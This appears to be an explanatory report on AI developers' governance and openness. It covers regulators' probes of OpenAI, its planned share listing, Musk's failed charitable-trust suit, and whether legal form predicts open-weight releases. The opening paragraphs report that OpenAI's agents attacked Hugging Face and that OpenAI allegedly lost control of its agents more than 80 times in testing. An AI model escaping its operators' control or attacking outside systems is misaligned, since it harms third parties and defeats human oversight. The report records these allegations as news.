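Several authorities investigated OpenAI during the first year of its new structure, mostly over safety. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that 42 state attorneys general were examining user safety, data practices and child protection. In August, California opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It then served a subpoena, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

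On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

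Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which he could have used against any company. The memorandum may still become relevant because clause 18 requires OpenAI to give his office timely information about its operations, and the alleged refusals would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The safety committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it had the authority to demand safer testing before the attack.

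If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might delay some releases but would not give anyone the weights. The case shows that Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court a year after making a deal with it, so the memorandum's clauses are probably more than a formality.

### The planned share offering

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing on 8 June 2026. The company was then valued at $852 billion and warned that a listing "may be a while", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September it ruled out listing that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By 1 December it was planning to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It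 was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

Investors who bought shares on the stock market would not be able to choose the directors, because the Foundation would keep the Class N stock. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, thinks this will surprise many investors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026), written by two coalition members, sets out the concern and argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, should pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks of its structure. Fuller disclosure would also help users, particularly if it revealed how far the safety committee's powers extend.

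A stock market listing would probably increase the pressure to keep the best models closed. New shareholders would be paying for future profits, which OpenAI earns by selling access. The Foundation could resist, since shareholders cannot elect a replacement board, but their confidence would also determine the value of the Foundation's own shares.

Listing would also make it much easier for stockholders to sue the directors over the public benefit. While the company is private, they need 2% of its shares to sue, worth about $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once it is listed, $2 million of shares would be enough, which a coalition of charities could afford. The charities could ask a court whether the directors had weighed the mission at all when they withdrew a model or raised its price. They would be unlikely to win an order to publish weights, because directors can satisfy the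 duty to balance by considering openness and deciding against it.

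## Musk v. OpenAI: whether a promise to be open source could be enforced in court

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor to hold it to its founding purpose. He had given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he told a federal court in California that he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. If the court had agreed, OpenAI would have had a legal duty to be open source. The court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, without deciding whether the terms existed.

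Musk first sued in state court in February 2024 but withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing. He sued again in federal court in August 2024, and that suit grew to 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also decided the dispute over OpenAI's name, dismissed many of them early, including one that OpenAI had broken an express contract. Musk later dropped his implied contract claim. His case for openness therefore depended on charitable trust law, which can bind a charity without a contract.

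### How a gift becomes a charitable trust

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use property only for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. In her January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a claimant must prove that the donor showed an intention to create a trust, that there is property for the trust to cover, and that the purpose is charitable.

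A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a trust under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that California courts use for guidance. An unrestricted gift of $1 million to a hospital is therefore an ordinary donation, but if the donor gives the money to support medical research, the gift creates a trust and the hospital may spend the money only on that purpose.

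In its request to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had made ordinary donations. It said the terms he described only repeated the goals in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and Charter, and that every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's stated goals. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a gift can match an organisation's mission and still have a specific purpose. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though medical research is a large part of what the hospital does.

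Her answer still leaves a problem for the open source term. The certificate said only that OpenAI would "seek to" open source its technology "when applicable". OpenAI could have met a term that went no further than that while keeping many models closed. If Musk's term was stricter, he needed evidence that he had made this clear when he gave the money.

### Who may sue to enforce a trust

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court also let trustees and other people with a "special interest" sue, partly because an attorney general cannot realistically watch over every charity. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public.

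Donors later gained more scope to enforce the terms of their gifts. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had funded at UCLA. The gift had detailed conditions, and the money was to pass to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet them. The 2012 edition of the Restatement lists the "settlor", the person who creates a trust, among those who may enforce it, whereas the 1959 edition had excluded settlors.

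OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted this change, and that donors could sue only if they had kept a right to get the property back. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and allowed Musk to sue, pointing out that the UCLA money would have gone to another school, not back to the foundation. Her reading is reasonable, but she relied partly on what she called a "modern trend", and her ruling does not bind California state courts.

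OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in his donations before they reached it, because he had made them through intermediaries. He first gave through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, but the fund owns the money and the donor can only recommend where it goes. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could still sue, because he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She added that the opposite rule would significantly reduce the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

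Musk had also asked California's attorney general for "relator" status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused.

### The March 2025 order

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) puts his donations at more than $44 million and notes that no contract or gift document set out terms. Musk had to rely on emails and social media posts.

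In a June 2015 email, Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had himself considered making it a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" but thought Musk's chance of proving a trust was "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

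Most of these emails concern the nonprofit term. The one that comes closest to mentioning openness is from April 2016, when Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed". A company could claim to do that by offering a free chatbot.

Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless wrote in the order that if a trust existed, the public interest would favour protecting it, and she offered an early trial. Fortune (2025) quoted the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari, who compared Musk to a parent trying to choose a grown child's career and said that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. Her comparison fits most donors, but unlike a parent's hopes, a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust.

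Two months later OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, although it credited civic leaders and the attorneys general rather than Musk.

### The evidence that OpenAI had promised openness

On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, so her ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably believe him.

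Musk testified before trial that he had attached both terms to his gifts. An email from an unexpected witness, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott, also supported his case. Scott wrote it in March 2018, after Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, and could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is good evidence of how an informed outsider understood OpenAI, but weaker evidence of Musk's terms because, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, Scott had never spoken to Musk.

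According to the ruling on FindLaw, OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which the model could not be open source. If OpenAI had a duty to publish its technology, signing that agreement was probably its clearest breach. OpenAI had also moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit company, so the nonprofit, which had promised openness, no longer owned most of what it might have published.

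Musk's strongest evidence against OpenAI came from Greg Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after a meeting with Musk about the nonprofit's future, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that if they claimed to be committed to the nonprofit and switched to a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". A jury could have read this as proof that Musk's co-founders misled him about OpenAI's corporate form. The passages from the notes that appear in the ruling do not mention publishing models.

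### OpenAI's answer

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. OpenAI's lawyers also denied that Musk's gifts came with conditions. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted donations, and Musk had access to these records but did not object. His former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any conditions.

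OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, confronted Musk with the 2016 email exchange in which Musk had answered "Yup" to the idea of becoming less open as AI advanced. This is strong evidence against a promise to publish everything. Musk could still have argued that there was a narrower promise, covering the years before AI came close to human level.

OpenAI also showed that Musk had backed a for-profit plan. In discussions in 2017 and early 2018, he suggested that OpenAI attach itself to his car company Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman testified that Musk had asked for 90% of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI, and later for a smaller majority. Musk told the court that he had accepted the idea of a small for-profit subsidiary, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog" (Quartz, 2026). According to Piedmont Exedra, he also said that the investments of 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him because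 investors' returns were capped.

These admissions weakened the nonprofit term much more than the open source one, because an organisation can publish its weights or keep them secret whether or not it is a nonprofit. Meta and DeepSeek, for example, are for-profit companies that have published weights.

Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, not a nonprofit. He told the court that he had founded it to further his long-standing commitment to open-source AI. When Savitt asked whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model, Musk said, "No, but it will," according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury that a man who believed AI had to come from a nonprofit, open source organisation would have founded one.

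Her argument fairly challenged Musk's sincerity, but his actions in 2023 are weak evidence of what he and OpenAI agreed in 2016. Similarly, a donor who pays for a free clinic can enforce the terms of the gift even if he later opens a private clinic.

OpenAI did not claim to have remained open source. According to KTVU, OpenAI said it removed the words "open source" from its certificate because openness would have sped up its competitors. KTVU dates the change to 2022, but OpenAI's court filing dates it to April 2020, and the earlier date weakened Musk's position.

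### Why Musk lost

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Nine jurors heard claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a right to it). The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision with its verdict as guidance.

Under California law, Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. Each period began when he discovered the wrong or had reason to. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim failed if its period began before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim failed if its period began before August 2022.

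Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand how far until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. That deal initially capped what Microsoft could receive at $60 billion, with the cap rising by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases the cap would be about $370 billion, so Musk had some reason to call it illusory. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019.

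Musk's timing was even harder to defend on the open source term alone. By the end of June 2020, OpenAI had removed the words "open source" from its certificate and begun offering GPT-3 only through an API. When Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September, Musk commented publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open". The comment was some of his best evidence that he cared about openness, but it also showed that he knew OpenAI had become less open. He then waited almost four years to sue. What he said he learned in 2023 was about profits, which does not explain why he could not have complained earlier about closed models.

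On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims had been brought too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

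| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could Musk sue as a donor? | Yes, the judge ruled before the trial |
| Did he sue in time? | No |
| Did his gifts create a charitable trust? | Not decided |
| Did the trust require OpenAI to be open source? | Not decided |
| Did OpenAI breach the trust? | Not decided |
| Did Microsoft knowingly help? | Not decided, because the main claims had failed |

Savitt told reporters that the verdict was substantive, not technical, while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt is right that the jury decided what Musk knew and when. But it made no finding about OpenAI's conduct, and the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the verdict left the core claims undecided.

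The court would have had difficulty ruling on the open source promise. It would have had to decide whether the promise, made in 2016, eight years before the Open Source Initiative defined open source AI, covered research papers, code, weights or all three. It would also have had to decide whether OpenAI could satisfy the promise by releasing a smaller model such as gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed.

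### The planned appeal

After the verdict, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that Gonzalez Rogers would still issue a written ruling. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) describes only that announcement, although its headline suggests he had already appealed. Public reports do not make clear whether he had filed the appeal by December 2026.

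Musk would probably struggle to win an appeal. In a Reuters report carried by Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the question of timing was factual, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. If he won, he would most likely get a new chance to prove that a trust existed.

Even if Musk had won everything he asked for, OpenAI might not have had to open any of its models. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI could have met all of these demands without releasing its model weights.

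### Who is left to enforce a promise of openness

Few donors will be in a better position than Musk to enforce such a promise in court. He gave more than a quarter of the $133 million that OpenAI received in donations between 2016 and 2020, co-chaired its board, had years of emails with its founders, and could afford the lawyers. He persuaded the judge that a donor may sue, but he had no document stating the terms of his donations, and he filed his case too late.

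A future donor could avoid the last two problems. A foundation paying for a new model could sign an agreement that requires the developer to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 within a year of training. If the developer failed to do so, any unspent money would go to another institute under the agreement. The UCLA gift worked in much the same way. With a fixed deadline, the foundation would know when the developer had broken the agreement and would have little excuse for suing late. But the agreement would cover only the model the foundation paid for, and the foundation could decide not to sue.

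Attorneys general are the main enforcers of a charity's purpose because they can act without having donated to it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have pressed OpenAI over its old commitment to open source, but the terms they accepted in October 2025 do not require it to publish models. In her closing argument, Eddy cited the two officials' oversight as a reason to trust OpenAI's foundation.

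Users have no similar claim. The fees a hospital pays for GPT-5.6 are not a gift for a charitable purpose. Using OpenAI's products does not give the hospital the special interest that *Holt* requires, because hundreds of millions of other people use them too. If the hospital thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission, it can write to the attorney general, who does not have to act.

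## Whether corporate structure predicts openness at other developers

In his lawsuit, Musk treated openness and nonprofit status as two parts of the same promise. If legal form affects openness, developers with different legal forms should release their models differently.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | A trust elects most directors; the founders control the other seats | Hosted Claude models |
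| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by its two founders | Hosted Gemini models; weights for the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Hosted Muse Wonder; weights for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | Hosted Grok models; weights for some older versions |
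| Mistral | Private French company | Its founders and investors | Weights for many models; others hosted only |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company, preparing to list | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Weights under the MIT licence, and a hosted service |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | American nonprofit | No shareholders; the directors include the founder's sister | Weights, data and code |

Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek all publish some weights, though none of them has a special public purpose. Anthropic has a public purpose in its charter but has never published the weights of a Claude model. The nonprofit is the only developer in this comparison that routinely publishes everything.

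xAI has published weights under two legal forms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, listed it in July 2025 as a Nevada benefit corporation, and noted that Nevada's attorney general, unlike Delaware's, can sue such a company for drifting from its mission. But CNBC reported the next month that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. xAI published Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 two months before that date, and Grok 2.5 under a more restrictive licence of its own in August 2025.

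### Google's hosted and downloadable models

Google is a useful check because its legal form has stayed the same while the openness of its releases has varied. In 2019 it published T5 with its training data and code, and T5 is one of the five models that passed the Open Source Initiative's tests. But Google keeps its Gemini models on its own servers. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, led Artificial Analysis's index until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

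Google also publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models based on the same research as Gemini. The largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025, has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single accelerator. Google released it under its own terms, which ban certain uses.

Google is even paying another organisation, Ai2, to open one of its models. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Ai2 received about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn the weather model NeuralGCM into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 also plans to release the training code.

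Alphabet's corporate form can't explain why Google treats these models so differently. A better explanation is that free Gemini weights would compete with a service Google sells, while a small Gemma model or a climate tool takes few customers from that service. When Google published T5, it had no comparable service to protect.

### Anthropic's trust and stock-market listing

Anthropic has gone further than most companies to limit its investors' power. Its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. In 2023 it also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Special shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit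 Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors by the time of the listing. Five classes of shares now separate financial rights from control of the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
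| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' special share lapses if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no end date. In October 2026 the trust had an empty fifth seat and four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

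Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sold all but about 24 million of the shares. The buyers cannot outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors, so they cannot force Anthropic to open its models or to keep them closed. They can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit, but suing now requires $2 million of shares, or about 24,100 at the offering price.

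The trust could appoint directors who favour publishing weights. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so the trust cannot give the company instructions. The founders could also resist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

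### Why Anthropic keeps its models hosted

In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He worries about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, because a developer can hardly monitor or restrict a downloaded model and can never withdraw it.

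He is particularly worried about biology, because a sufficiently capable model might help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He therefore rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wants the results used to determine how risky open models are.

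Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks fear rules that entrench the largest companies. Amodei's proposal partly addresses that fear, because it would cover Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities.

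Amodei's safety argument is a good reason to withhold the weights of Anthropic's newest models but a poor reason to withhold those of its old ones. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, and anyone can now download much more capable models from other developers. By Amodei's standard, the weights of Claude 3 Opus would probably count as a public good. Anthropic may have other reasons to keep them private, such as hiding its methods from competitors, but it can't plausibly cite the danger of misuse.

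### How Ai2 pays for open models

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Like OpenAI, it was meant to develop AI for humanity's benefit. Ai2's chief executive told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Newsday, that it builds "truly open" systems.

In *Olmo 3*, the announcement of its November 2025 language models, Ai2 describes publishing the "entire model flow", meaning the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training, along with the final weights. Researchers can use these to trace a model's behaviour back to the data, or to restart training from an earlier point with different data.

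Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open releases to uncover unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. A hospital choosing a model would want to know about the medical gaps. With most other models, hosted or downloadable, researchers could not search the training data for the cause of such gaps.

However, Ai2's models are well behind the leading ones. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, but not to the best hosted models of the time. Ai2 reported that an earlier and much larger model, Tulu 3 405B, rivalled models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on several benchmarks. But Ai2 made Tulu by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, so the result depended on a company's decision to publish its model's weights.

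On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models for studying how AI learns. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, they have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, so the largest is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. Ai2 made them small so that researchers with modest computers could use them, but they cannot replace a leading model.

Money is the main constraint. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are supporting a $152 million, five-year project at Ai2 to build open models for science. That total might not pay for a single leading model. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told the technology news site GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations.

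Ai2's main funder is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen planned before his death. GeekWire reported in March 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals and was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that month and joined Microsoft with several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead OLMo.

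Ai2 said it would continue OLMo, and the fund said the institute's mission had not changed. Anyone who has saved an OLMo model can keep using it. But future models depend on grants, and nonprofit status does not oblige a donor to renew those grants.

### Lévesque's study of three companies

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) asks whether business structure affects what AI companies do. She compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with Anthropic and with OpenAI at each stage of its restructuring. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, so she can check whether the companies with special structures follow that aim more closely. She also examines legal ways to enforce a mission.

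Lévesque concludes that all three companies ultimately "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interests. One reason she gives is that AI is expensive, so each company has to keep raising money to train and run its models. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Her conclusion fits the record on open weights, but "any" is probably too strong a word when she writes of "any" tension. When Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, it put its stated security concerns ahead of sales, which reduced access to its models.

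Three companies, or the seven in the table, are too few to measure the effect of legal form. Adding more would be difficult because special structures are rare. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, found them at only 4 of 96 American AI start-ups.

The companies also chose their own structures. Founders who worry about dangerous AI may be more likely both to create a trust and to keep their models' weights private, in which case the trust did not cause the secrecy. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have published as an ordinary corporation.

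A few cases can still disprove a general rule that corporate structure determines openness. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation but does not publish its models' weights, while DeepSeek has published the weights of its best model without having a special corporate structure.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers can compare companies' disclosures more systematically than their governance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover how a company made its main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover the model's distribution and use. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

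The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. This may be partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet.

| Company | Model | Weights published? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 |
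| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

Publishing weights earns only one point directly. The five companies that published weights averaged 50, compared with 35 for the other eight, but IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30. A company can therefore let everyone download its model and still disclose less overall than Anthropic does about a hosted one.

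The scores do not follow companies' legal form either. IBM is an ordinary listed company and has the highest score in the Index's history, while Google scored only five points below Anthropic. The type of customer seems to matter more, since companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. Business buyers probably ask more questions before signing a contract. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the Index, concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

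The Index does not cover Ai2. The companies have since replaced most of the models it scored, so the Index is better evidence about companies' habits in 2025 than about any model on sale now.

### Legal form, money or competition?

Legal form explains the least about how open a developer is. Without changing its legal form, Meta closed its flagship model and later reopened a version of it. OpenAI published gpt-oss under its old structure and gpt-oss-safeguard the day after adopting the new one. The best evidence that legal form matters is that nonprofits and public projects produced most of the fully open models. Ai2 is one example, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions another, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

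But these organisations also have no investors to repay and no model sales to protect. OpenAI's nonprofit began in the same position, but nonprofit control did not keep its models open once it decided it needed far more money than donors would give. A nonprofit can probably stay fully open as long as grants cover the work it wants to do.

The need for revenue explains more, including why Ai2's models are small and why companies tend to give away small models and sell large ones. Mistral kept Medium 3 hosted in 2025 even though it was well behind the leaders, which makes sense for a company that needs paying customers. But money cannot be the whole explanation. Meta could afford to give away Muse Spark, since advertising pays for most of its work, but at first it didn't. DeepSeek and Moonshot published very large models that must have been expensive to train.

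Competitive position best explains the timing. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. A leading company can charge for access to something nobody else has, while a trailing company can use free weights to attract developers who would otherwise ignore it, as Moonshot did after its first closed model drew little interest.

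Staying closed may also help a developer stay ahead, because a company that charges for its best model has more money to train the next one. Either way, someone trying to predict a developer's next release should ask what the developer sells and whether free weights would compete with it. Asking this about Google would have led to a correct prediction of how it treated Gemini and Gemma, whereas reading Alphabet's certificate of incorporation would not have helped.

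### Should a well-governed developer publish its models?

Openness may be the wrong test of these structures, because their creators mostly had other aims. Fan and Nguyen, who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for a Harvard law journal, find that safety concerns motivated all three structures. Anthropic says it designed its trust for decisions whose consequences reach far beyond the company. The strongest power over releases in OpenAI's agreement with California is likewise the power to stop a release.

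On this view, a board that keeps a dangerous model private is doing its job. If Anthropic's directors refused for ten years to publish any leading model, that might show the trust had chosen them well.

It might also show that they were protecting revenue, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board should decide whether to release a dangerous model. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, argued in a 2024 article quoted by TIME that self-regulation without outside oversight is unenforceable, especially when companies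 can make immense profits.

Secrecy can also hide restrictions that have little to do with public safety. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's usefulness for developing competing AI models without telling users when this happened. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it. After researchers protested, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible.

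The safety argument justifies keeping some weights private, but not secrecy about how a company decides what to release. Anthropic could publish who has the final say on a release, and whether the directors chosen by the trust have ever delayed one, without helping anyone build a weapon. It could also let outside testers examine a model before release and publish their findings, as Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would partly require. These steps would not let a hospital download Claude, but they would give it some evidence that Anthropic withholds the weights for safety reasons.
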